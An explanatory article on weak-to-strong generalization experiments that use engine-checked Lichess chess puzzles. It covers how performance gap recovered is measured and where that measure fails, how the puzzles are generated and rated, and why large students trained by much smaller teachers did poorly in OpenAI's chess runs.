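# Chess puzzles with engine-checked solutions as a test of weak-to-strong generalization

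## The experiment and how its results are measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model is trained on a less capable model's answers and ends up better than that model. Researchers have looked for it in several kinds of task, including chess puzzles, because of a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers steer language models largely by having people judge the output and training the model towards what they rate highly, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the experiment, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably judge whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem in nearly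 the same terms.

A second difficulty is confirming that a training method works when the task is too hard for its supervisors, because scoring the trained system requires correct answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that experiments are impractical in domains where human experts really do struggle, because there is no way to measure progress. OpenAI got around this by using a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a larger model to stand in for the system that outstrips its supervisor. The task has correct answers, but the experimenters withhold them from the larger model.

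### Three training runs

Both models begin as pretrained language models, which are neural networks that have already learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Finetuning trains such a network further on a much smaller set of examples for one task. Each example pairs an input, such as a chess position, with a label, such as a move. Finetuning gradually adjusts the network's weights to make the label a more probable output for that input, whether or not the label is correct.

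The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Researchers finetune the small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor, or teacher. It then answers a fresh set of problems, and its answers, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
2. They finetune the larger model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They take another copy of the larger model and finetune it on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

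All three models are tested on the same problems, which none of them saw in training. The supervisor also has to label problems it wasn't trained on, because it could repeat memorized answers to its training problems, and the labels would then overstate its skill.

The ceiling run would be impossible in the situation the experiment imitates, where nobody has the answers, but Burns and colleagues allowed it for measurement. They also admit that they checked students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of their language tasks in reserve.

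### Performance gap recovered

OpenAI's paper condensed the three test scores into one figure, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

In an invented example, a small model, the supervisor, finds the right move in 30% of the test puzzles. A larger model trained on the supervisor's moves, the student, finds it in 45%. The same larger model trained on correct moves finds it in 60%, which is the ceiling. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. If the supervisor was about as accurate on the fresh puzzles it labeled for the student as on the test puzzles, about 70% of the student's training labels were wrong.

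A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, notes the odd consequence that a student that learned to copy its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher, and above 1 if it does better than the ceiling. Later work has continued to use the measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and formula, and in 2026 Anthropic had a team of AI research agents try to raise PGR.

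The formula omits the zero-shot baseline, which is the strong model's score before any training on the task. In the invented case, PGR is 0.5 whatever the baseline was. Training on the weak labels would have raised the model's score by 35 points from a baseline of 10%, but lowered it by 5 points from a baseline of 50%.

The same thing happens with real models. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, reports a measure called recovery, which replaces the supervisor's accuracy in PGR with the zero-shot baseline. Two of the study's runs, both using unfiltered weak labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher, score very differently under the two measures. The PGR values here are calculated from the study's reported accuracies.

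| | General-knowledge questions, 13-billion-parameter student | Chess puzzles, 7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| Zero-shot baseline | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Student accuracy | 74.7% | 37.0% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| PGR | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Recovery | 12% | 70% |

On general knowledge, the larger model was already so far ahead of its teacher that it would have had a PGR of 0.81 without any training. In chess, recovery is the measure that makes the student look better. With a baseline of zero, recovery is student accuracy divided by ceiling accuracy, so a student that only matched its teacher would have a recovery of 54%. The recovery percentages in the Johns Hopkins chess results therefore cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's PGRs.

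A zero-shot score of zero may also mean either that the model knows nothing about chess or that it knows something but fails to answer in the form the test accepts. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported a notably poor zero-shot score for a 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and interpreted it in the second way, as a sign of ability that training had not yet brought out.

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling score close together, because it divides by the gap between them. On a test of 1,000 puzzles, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An error of that size in the student's score moves PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 30 points and by 0.8 if it is 2 points. Mallen and colleagues adapted PGR to probes, small classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activations. On one of their datasets, the floor and the ceiling both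 rounded to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the PGRs of their probing methods ranged from 5.38 down to −23.80. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of its results because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap between them to avoid this problem.

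The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading. Burns and colleagues meant it to represent everything the strong model knows, but in practice it is the result of one training run on a certain number of correct labels. In the Johns Hopkins study, some chess students scored above it after training on well-chosen weak labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ceiling is too low because it leaves out whatever the teacher knows and the student does not.

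Other comparisons fill some of these gaps. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with the same strong model finetuned directly on the few correct labels available. If the ratio is below 1, finetuning on those labels works better than using the weak supervisor. The simplest remedy is to report the accuracies themselves, including the zero-shot baseline, and to treat PGR as a summary of some of them.

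### Why a student might pass its teacher, and why it might not

Finetuning pushes the student towards the teacher's move in every position, including those where the teacher blundered, so the student might be expected to do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues observe that, with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The risk is greatest when the teacher's errors follow a pattern that is easy to learn. For example, if the teacher captures any undefended piece, the student can learn a simple rule that predicts the labels well but fails in exactly those puzzles where the capture is a trap.

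There is reason to expect more because a strong model may already have learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. The labels then only need to indicate which task the model should perform. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes this as eliciting latent knowledge. On this account, the strong model learns "play the best move" more easily than "play what this particular small model would play", even though the second description fits the labels better.

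In EleutherAI's account, the training data are stronger evidence for the teacher's flawed heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Which one the student ends up following depends partly on how long and how intensively it is trained. OpenAI saw signs of this in a task where models predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data.

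Goel and colleagues propose that a student can also gain from its weaker supervisor's labels when they contain knowledge the student lacks. For example, two models that each get half of the questions right may fail on entirely different halves. Across 12 pairs of models, they found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's. This correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from the supervisor's knowledge and how much from the student's own.

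One method that Anthropic's agents devised relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where Wen and colleagues report that those predictions were much weaker.

The experiment's results may also be too optimistic. Present models have had little chance to learn what mistakes a smaller model makes, whereas future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid now than it will be later, which Burns and colleagues list as one of the ways their analogy fails.

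### What chess adds

Each question in the language tasks of OpenAI's study had two possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time. In a chess puzzle, the model has to write out a move, and guesses are rarely right since a typical position has about thirty legal moves.

The more important difference is the answer key. A chess engine is a program that picks moves by working through possible continuations, scoring the resulting positions, and choosing the move that leaves its side best off against the strongest replies it can find. Stockfish, the engine that checks the puzzle solutions, plays far better than any human or any of the language models in these experiments. The key can therefore be trusted in positions where a strong human player would go wrong, and researchers can score a student on problems that neither they nor its teacher could judge.

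Chess also comes with a developed way of measuring difficulty. Players have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength computed from results against rated opponents. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and one rated 400 points above, about 0.91. Puzzles are rated on a similar scale, and a puzzle's rating rises when strong players fail to solve it. Researchers can therefore sort a test set by difficulty without judging the difficulty themselves, and can check whether a student model solves the kind of puzzles its teacher fails to solve.

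Teachers are available at almost any strength. They can be language models of different sizes, engines limited in how far ahead they search, or networks such as Maia that imitate human players of a given rating. This range is useful because OpenAI's chess students did fairly well when the teacher was close to them in size and badly when it was much smaller, and researchers can find where the change begins only by testing teachers at a series of strengths.

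### The engine as examiner and as teacher

An engine can verify the answer key in this experiment or supply the moves on which the student trains, and these two roles are easily confused. In both the OpenAI and the Johns Hopkins chess experiments, the teachers were small language models, and the engine only verified the answer key. If Stockfish at full strength supplied the student's labels, the run would be a ceiling run rather than a test of weak supervision.

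The correct answers should be used only to train the weak supervisor, train the ceiling model, and score the test. They should stay out of the student's training, but they can leak into it even when none is used as a label. For example, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried stopping their students' training when accuracy against the correct answers peaked. On language tasks, this raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They called this cheating and used it only as a diagnostic.

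The Johns Hopkins method uses one set of puzzles with engine-checked solutions to learn which of the teacher's moves to trust. It then applies what it learned to a separate set whose solutions the student never sees. This corresponds to a human supervisor who can check some answers but not the most important ones, which is a milder assumption than having no answers at all.

One experiment can use Stockfish both to supply the labels, with its search limited to a few moves ahead, and to grade the test, with ample time to search. The supervision still counts as weak as long as the student never sees the moves Stockfish finds when grading.

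## How chess puzzles get their solutions, ratings and scores

Both main chess experiments take their puzzles from Lichess, a free website where people play chess and practise on positions from earlier games. Lichess publishes the puzzles as a single file, which contained 6,057,356 puzzles as of its 29 July 2026 update. The dataset card lists the licence as CC0 1.0, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse the data without permission.

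### A puzzle with a rating of 695

Burns and colleagues print one of the easier puzzles in full. Chess notation names each square by a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8, with White's pieces starting on rows 1 and 2. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "#" checkmate.

White has just played 22.Rc1, attacking Black's queen on c6. Material is level, and the obvious reaction is to move the queen to safety. But White's king on g1 is trapped behind its own pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and the bishop on e3 is both protecting the rook on c1 and blocking the e-file. Without the bishop there, Black's rook on e8 could reach White's back row.

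Black plays 22...Qxc1+, giving up the queen for a rook. If White recaptures with 23.Bxc1, the bishop leaves the e-file and 23...Re1 is checkmate. White's only other legal reply is to block with 23.Qd1, but 23...Qxd1 is also checkmate.

### From a played game to a stored solution

Lichess began with 600 million games that already had a computer analysis. An analysis gives each position an evaluation in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive numbers when White is ahead. In a sample game on Lichess's database page, White's 11th move changes the evaluation from −0.12, which is practically level, to −3.15, a loss of about the value of a knight or bishop. Positions that follow such a blunder make natural puzzles because the other player has a chance that did not exist a move earlier.

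Lichess then had Stockfish search the interesting positions again, to 40 million nodes each. A node is one position that the engine reaches while trying out continuations. Some puzzles need a search of this size. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), which trained models on the Lichess collection to compose new puzzles, presents a position in which White wins only by sacrificing both rooks. Even Stockfish does not find the winning move immediately. Generating the Lichess collection took more than 100 years of processor time.

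Puzzles can have an answer key because every move the solver has to find must be an "only move", meaning that any alternative would leave the solver considerably worse off. Lichess's page gives no numerical threshold for "considerably". The one exception is for mates in one. If several moves give checkmate immediately, Lichess keeps the puzzle and accepts any of them from a person solving it on the site, although the file lists only one.

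People play a smaller part in preparing the puzzles than the project's founders intended. Ecosyste.ms' *lichess puzzler*, a catalogue copy of the generator's project page, describes one program that proposes candidates with Stockfish and another that people use to review and categorize every puzzle by hand. In the present collection, according to Lichess, software assigns the themes, such as "fork" or "mate in 2", and players' votes then refine them. The correctness of the solutions therefore depends on the engine.

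Lichess stores the position before the opponent's last move, followed by a list of moves. The first move in the list is the opponent's, usually the blunder, and the solution starts with the second. In a Lichess forum thread, *Am I missing something in the puzzles database*, a programmer writing a puzzle tool took the first stored move for the answer and found that it lost the game outright. A researcher who made the same mistake would train the model on blunders. In this format, the line that ends with the rook mating on e1 would read a1c1 c6c1 e3c1 e8e1, where each entry gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The label is the second entry, c6c1, which Burns and colleagues write as Qxc1+.

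### How puzzles get their ratings

Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the person and the puzzle. The person wins by solving it and otherwise loses, and both ratings change accordingly. Burns and colleagues call the method the standard Elo algorithm, but Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later relative of Elo that calculates expected scores in much the same way. By the Elo formula, someone with a puzzle rating of 695 should solve the queen sacrifice about half the time, and someone with a puzzle rating of 1,500 about 99 times in 100. Lichess keeps puzzle ratings separate from game ratings, so a player with a game rating of 2,000 does not necessarily have an even chance of solving a puzzle rated 2,000.

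Glicko-2 also gives every rating a deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is and tends to shrink as results come in. The true rating should lie within about two deviations of the listed rating 95% of the time. One of Lichess's sample puzzles has a rating of 1,760 and a deviation of 80, so its true rating could plausibly be anywhere between 1,600 and 1,920.

Ratings also change between editions of the file. Puzzle 00008 has a rating of 1,830 after 228 attempts in the forum programmer's copy, and 1,942 after 7,530 attempts in the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Ratings in the Hugging Face copy range from 399 to about 3,370, with deviations as high as 500. Some puzzles in it have no recorded attempts, so their ratings are only starting values. Experiments that split puzzles by rating can reduce this noise by leaving out puzzles with large deviations.

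This measure of difficulty first made the puzzles useful for research on generalization. Burns and colleagues credit their dataset to Schwarzschild and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to study whether a network trained on easy problems can solve harder ones. The Schwarzschild group's work includes the paper *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. Lichess's ratings come from people, but most collections of problems have no comparable difficulty score, so researchers have to construct one, often from how well models do on each problem.

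Burns and colleagues warn that puzzles easy for humans can be hard for models, and the other way round. This is the main weakness of using the ratings to predict difficulty for a model. The rating also describes the whole sequence of moves, while the model has to produce only the first. In the puzzle rated 695, a person has to find both 22...Qxc1+ and the mate that follows.

The difference can be larger in long puzzles. One puzzle in Lichess's sample rows, rated 2,671, requires four moves from the solver, who plays Black: a rook check on e1, a capture of the bishop on c1, a queen check on h6 and a capture of the rook that has since moved to c1. A model that plays the first rook check, for whatever reason, gets full credit for a puzzle that most people fail to solve. Sorting a test set by rating therefore sorts it only roughly by the difficulty of the first move.

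### What the model reads

Burns and colleagues give the model the whole game up to the puzzle and let it continue the text. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe only the current position, as a list of pieces and squares. The table shows an example from the first study in both formats. The entry on the right is that example converted to the second study's layout.

| Game record (OpenAI, 2023) | Piece list (Johns Hopkins, 2026) |
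|---|---|
| 1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5 [and so on to] 21. Be3 21... b6 22. Rc1 22... | Side to move: Black; Castling rights: -; En passant: -; Halfmove: 1; Fullmove: 22 |
| | White: c1 Rook; g1 King; b2 Pawn; f2 Pawn; g2 Pawn; h2 Pawn; a3 Pawn; e3 Bishop; d4 Queen |
| | Black: f5 Bishop; b6 Pawn; c6 Queen; a7 Pawn; f7 Pawn; g7 Pawn; h7 Pawn; e8 Rook; g8 King |

The game record is a familiar format for OpenAI's models, because their pretraining data included chess games in this notation, restricted to players with Elo ratings of 1800 or more. The model has already learned to continue such a record with a plausible move, so it can attempt puzzles with no further training. However, it tends to predict what a fairly strong player would do next, which is not always the best move. If a puzzle's source game was in the pretraining data, the model may also have been trained on the move the player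 actually made, whether or not that move was correct.

The drawback of this format is that the text never gives the position. To determine that a bishop is on e3, the model has to track 43 individual moves by the two players. OpenAI's other printed example, rated 2,253, comes after 82 individual moves. Its solution is 42.Qf5, a quiet move that neither captures nor gives check. A model could fail this puzzle because it cannot find the idea or because it has lost track of a piece, and the score would be the same.

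A piece list spares a language model the work of figuring out where each piece stands, but the model has probably seen few positions written this way. That may help explain why models without finetuning had a zero-shot score of zero in the Johns Hopkins study and often failed to produce a valid move. The researchers had to train even the weak supervisors briefly, on 10,000 puzzles with correct solutions, before using them to produce weak labels.

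The models therefore had to learn different things from finetuning in the two studies. OpenAI's larger models could already play reasonable moves and had to shift from likely moves to the best ones, whereas the Johns Hopkins models also had to learn how to answer. The format may not account for the whole difference in zero-shot scores, because OpenAI used the GPT-4 family and the Johns Hopkins group used openly available models with at most 14 billion parameters. Separating the effects of format and model would require running the same model on both formats.

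### First-move accuracy

In both studies, the model produces one move per puzzle, which counts as correct if it matches the first move of the stored solution. An illegal move, or text that is not a move, counts as wrong. First-move accuracy is the share of test puzzles the model gets right. OpenAI's test set has 5,000 puzzles.

To get a move from a model, Burns and colleagues always take its most probable output. Uzunoğlu and colleagues try three settings, one that does the same and two that choose among probable outputs with some randomness, and report the best accuracy for each model. Picking the best of three results on the test puzzles raises scores slightly, but it does so for students, supervisors and ceiling models alike.

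Exact matching takes little compute and requires no judgment, but it rejects some good moves. Suppose Black has only a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and White has a rook on a1 and a queen on d1. Both Ra8 and Qd8 are checkmate. Lichess would accept either from a person, but if the file contains Ra8, a model that plays Qd8 scores nothing.

Under Lichess's rule, this should affect the first move only in one-move puzzles, because longer puzzles must have only one good first move. Lichess's *Puzzle Themes* page counts 969,583 one-move puzzles, about 15% of the roughly 6.4 million puzzles it sorts by goal (checkmate, crushing advantage, smaller advantage or equality). The share with a second mate must be smaller. Such cases do seem to occur. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to check moves that the key marked wrong and found many that were at least as good as the stored ones.

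These errors distort PGR less than they distort the accuracies. If they lower the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model by the same number of points, or by the same fraction, PGR stays the same. PGR would change if one model matched the key's choices more often than the others for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, a ceiling model trains on stored moves and might learn which of two mates Lichess tends to store.

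The opposite error is to give credit for a move the model chose for a bad reason. In the puzzle rated 695, Black has 51 legal moves. Only three are captures, and two of those give check: 22...Qxc1+, which wins, and 22...Qxg2+, which loses the queen for a pawn. A model that picked at random between the captures that give check would get this puzzle right half the time without seeing the mate on e1. Many puzzles are solved by a forcing move like this, so a crude preference for checks and captures can score far higher than random guessing.

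Requiring the model to play the whole line, as Lichess requires of people, would expose many of these guesses. In this puzzle, the model would have to follow the queen sacrifice with the mate. The model's task would also be closer to what the rating measures. However, each puzzle would take several rounds, and the scorer would need to accept alternative mates at the end.

### Scoring a move by its evaluation

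First-move accuracy also treats all wrong moves alike. A move that keeps half of the available advantage scores the same as one that loses the game. The alternative is to let an engine evaluate the position after the model's move and compare it with the position after the best move:

evaluation loss = evaluation after the best move − evaluation after the model's move

Both evaluations are from the point of view of the side to move in the puzzle. If the best move leaves that side 700 centipawns ahead and the model's move leaves it 300 ahead, the loss is 400. If the model's move leaves it 500 behind, the loss is 1,200. An alternative checkmate would have a loss of zero.

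The raw difference is a poor score on its own. Forced mates have no centipawn value, and a drop from 900 to 600 hardly changes who will win, whereas a drop from 150 to −150 probably does. A scorer can address both problems by first converting evaluations into expected results, counting a forced mate as a certain win. The scorer can then compute PGR from average expected results instead of accuracies.

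The engine's evaluation also depends on how long it searches. Lichess publishes a separate file with evaluations of nearly 395 million positions, and its sample entry records three searches of one position with White to move. One search visited 162 million nodes and ranked a pawn advance to h6 first at 190 centipawns, just ahead of a bishop move to e4 at 186. Another visited 207 million nodes and ranked the bishop move first at 311. The correct move in an exact-match key would depend on which search produced it, while a score based on evaluation would treat the two moves as nearly equal.

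Both searches were several times larger than the 40 million nodes that Lichess spends on a puzzle. The puzzle solutions are more dependable than this comparison suggests, because the only-move rule is meant to exclude positions where two moves are this close. The rule also limits how much a graded score can add, since most wrong answers are much worse than the right one. Grading would be most useful for measuring how badly a model fails, for example whether a student trained on weak labels has stopped losing pieces even where it still misses the solution. It would not correct for lucky guesses, because 22...Qxc1+ gets full marks whatever the model would have played next.

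## What happened when small models taught large ones to solve puzzles

OpenAI published its chess results in December 2023 and presented a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Large models did fairly well when their teacher was close to them in size, but they barely outperformed the smallest teachers, and some solved fewer puzzles than they could without any puzzle training.

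### The models and the training runs

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. The models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest is GPT-4 itself, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is one of the small models in this family, not GPT-2.

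The researchers drew their puzzles at random from the Lichess collection. They trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct first moves, then had it label another 50,000 with the single move it rated most probable. The student trained on those labels. Every model went through its training puzzles five times in batches of 32, or about 7,800 weight updates. The researchers tested the final version of every model on a further 5,000 puzzles, even if an earlier version might have been better.

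The researchers repeated this for many pairs of models, so they could hold the supervisor fixed and vary the size of the student, or the reverse. The chess runs differed from the study's other experiments in several ways besides the subject, which complicates comparison. The PGRs in the table come from naive finetuning, in which the student trains on all the weak labels as they are.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer |
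|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Two | Any move the model can write | Two |
| Weak label | A probability for each answer | One move | A probability |
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, based on the weak labels | No | No |
| PGR | Over 0.2 even across very large gaps, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 0.4 across small gaps | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 |
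| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Improves little, if at all |

A chess label carries less information than a label in the other two tasks. In those tasks, if a small model gives one answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, a student trained on those numbers can learn that the question was close. In chess the student receives only the move, so a blunder that the supervisor rated slightly more probable than the right move gets the same kind of label as a checkmate it rated nearly certain.

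### Small gaps and large gaps

PGR was positive for almost every pair of models in the study, so students nearly always beat their teachers. On the chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and a much larger student solved about as many puzzles as a small one. PGR rose substantially with larger teachers and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size.

The trend matters more than any single value, because the situation the experiment imitates could involve a very large gap between supervisor and student. For a given supervisor, PGR on the chess puzzles fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Even the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student had a median PGR of about 0.25 on the language tasks.

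PGR can fall as students get larger even if the larger students solve just as many puzzles. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its students all solve 30%, whatever their size. If the ceiling is 40% for a small student, 60% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.17 because the larger students fall further short of their ceilings.

It is less clear whether accuracy itself fell for the largest students. The December 2023 version of the paper describes the accuracy curves as concave, meaning that each increase in student size brought a smaller gain than the last. It also says they might show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. Burns and colleagues left this remark out of the conference version and kept only the finding about PGR. Both versions show the chess accuracies only as points on plots, so the safer reading is that accuracy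 levelled off.

The good results across small gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test puzzles. With 5,000 puzzles, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, a PGR of 0.4 means the student scored 4 points above the supervisor, several times that error. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

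### Students that did worse than with no training

Burns and colleagues also tested each model on the puzzles before any finetuning. The models had learned to continue records of chess games, so this zero-shot baseline was hard to beat, and it rose with model size. Some students of much weaker supervisors scored below it.

These students could still have a positive PGR, since the formula omits the baseline. A student can therefore beat its teacher and still be worse at puzzles than it was before training. In those cases, anyone who wanted the model to solve puzzles would have done better to discard the 50,000 labels and use the original model.

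Using the student model zero-shot is also possible in the situation the experiment imitates, because it requires no labels, but it is hard to know when to do so. OpenAI could see that training on the supervisor's labels had hurt the student because it had the answer key. Someone without one could observe only that the student now disagreed with the supervisor less often. EleutherAI draws a similar lesson from its experiments on language tasks. Even if a model generalizes well, confirming this requires a more reliable source of correct answers than the supervision that trained it.

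Even with correct labels, models that OpenAI trained only on easy puzzles did no better on hard ones than their zero-shot baselines. Finetuning changes which moves a model tends to produce, and it can make them worse even when every label is correct.

Training on a weak teacher's answers may harm the moves a model plays more than its internal representation of the right ones. The researchers tested this idea on a subset of the language tasks by training a simple probe on the models' internal activations, using correct answers in every case. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% of the time on models already finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning directly on correct answers reached 82%. Training on a weak teacher's answers had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations. OpenAI did not report this test for chess, but if the same is true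 there, a student that plays badly after this training may still represent the right move internally.

### How often students repeated the supervisor's move

The second diagnostic was student-supervisor agreement, the share of test puzzles in which both models give the same move. Agreement was consistently high across all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. For example, if a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student plays the same move in 45%, both must play the same wrong move in at least 25%.

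Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying in chess than in a task with two answers, because two models that both fail a puzzle can choose different wrong moves, while two that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. But models can also make the same mistake independently. If a queen is undefended, for example, both might take it and miss a mate. Comparing the supervisor's answers with the student's before training would show how much they already agreed.

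Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, in chess as in the other tasks. This is surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to fit the labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data are fairly limited.

On the language tasks, results improved as students agreed less with their supervisors. When a task has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, but in chess it can choose a different wrong move. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 of 100 puzzles, and a small student and a large one both solve those 20 and the same 5 others. The small student repeats 40 of the supervisor's wrong moves, and the large one repeats 25. The large student agrees with the supervisor on 45% of puzzles and the small one on 60%,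 but the large student solves no more puzzles because it has only replaced 15 copied mistakes with its own.

This would explain how agreement and PGR could both fall in chess. For the other two kinds of task, OpenAI separated the questions the supervisor got right from those it got wrong, which shows whether students were dropping its errors or its correct answers. For chess it reported only overall agreement, so the published results do not show how often the larger students found better moves, worse moves or different bad ones.

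### Possible reasons for the failure across large gaps

OpenAI did not isolate the cause. Several explanations fit the results, and most of the relevant tests used language or preference data.

Wrong labels are the obvious possible explanation. Guesses are rarely right in chess, so a student of the smallest models may have trained mostly on bad moves. Larger supervisors are more accurate, so the rise in PGR with supervisor size fits this explanation. It doesn't establish it, because larger supervisors are also closer to the student in size and may make different kinds of mistakes.

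Other results suggest that student performance depends on more than the share of correct labels. On language tasks, students trained on equally accurate labels performed very differently depending on which labels were wrong. In chess, OpenAI got better results from the same weak supervisors by passing their supervision through models of intermediate size. In the Johns Hopkins study, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a teacher that solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but a much larger student trained on its unfiltered labels solved 38.1%, close to the student's ceiling of 39.9%.

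The large number of possible moves might also matter, though it could either help or hurt the student. If the supervisor finds the right move in 20% of a group of similar positions and spreads its other choices evenly over ten wrong moves, the right move is still the most common label, and a student that learns the most common label will play it. With only two possible answers, the wrong one would be the most common label, at 80%. But if the chess supervisor nearly always makes the same mistake, such as capturing a particular pawn, the student will learn that mistake.

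Nobody tested whether the number of possible answers was decisive, for example by turning the puzzles into a choice between two moves. The chatbot task offers indirect evidence that it wasn't, since that task has only two possible answers, with probabilities as labels, and its PGRs were also poor.

The puzzle format made it harder to use the method that worked best on language tasks. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method also balances the student's predictions between the possible answers, which the researchers considered practical only when there are few of them.

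Another possibility is that the students trained too long. They went through the same 50,000 moves five times, with no early stopping if they began to learn their teacher's errors. On the chatbot task, OpenAI saw students far larger than their teachers get worse within a single pass, while students closer to their teachers in size usually kept improving. The chess results show the same contrast between large and small gaps in size.

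The language results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. On the language tasks, stopping early based on the weak labels gained about 5 points of PGR over training to the end, much less than the difference between chess and language at the largest gaps between supervisor and student. The largest students also repeated the supervisor's moves least often on new puzzles, which is evidence against simple overfitting, although they could have memorized the training labels without learning a rule that carried over to the test. Measuring accuracy after each of the five passes would largely settle the question, but OpenAI published such curves only for the other tasks.

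The fact that some students fell below their baselines also suggests that training suppressed an ability they already had. A small student has little chess skill to lose, so even poor labels can improve it by showing what kind of answer the test requires. A large student already plays reasonable moves, and training it on a much weaker model's choices can teach it to predict what that model would play instead of what a strong player would play. This explanation has the most direct support from the chess results, because it accounts for why students got worse and why this happened under much weaker supervisors.

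This explanation is not enough on its own, however. Large models also brought a great deal of knowledge to the language tasks. Burns and colleagues found that on seven of these tasks, the largest models often did about as well after seeing five solved examples in the prompt as after full finetuning. Yet weak labels suppressed that knowledge less than they suppressed chess knowledge. A likely explanation is that the chess labels displaced existing skill because they were mostly wrong, followed learnable patterns, and were repeated often enough. OpenAI's chess runs did not vary these conditions separately.

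For the chatbot task, the researchers suspected that the desired skill was not prominent enough in the base model for weak labels to bring it out, so they first trained the models on the conversations without the ratings. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. They thought it could help in all three settings but reported results only for this one. A chess version could train the student on unlabelled game records before introducing any weak labels.

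### What the students had already seen

The students had already trained on many games by human players rated 1800 or higher before they received any weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. The labels may only have had to bring out an ability the students had already learned from those games. A future model might learn superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, without ever seeing a person demonstrate them. Those abilities could be harder to bring out with weak labels.

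Leakage probably inflates the chess PGRs, so it does not explain the failure across large gaps. Students without prior exposure to chess games might have done even worse. But exposure to strong play also raises the zero-shot baseline, which leaves more room for weak labels to lower a student's accuracy. Weak labels might therefore do harm less often in models that had seen little chess.

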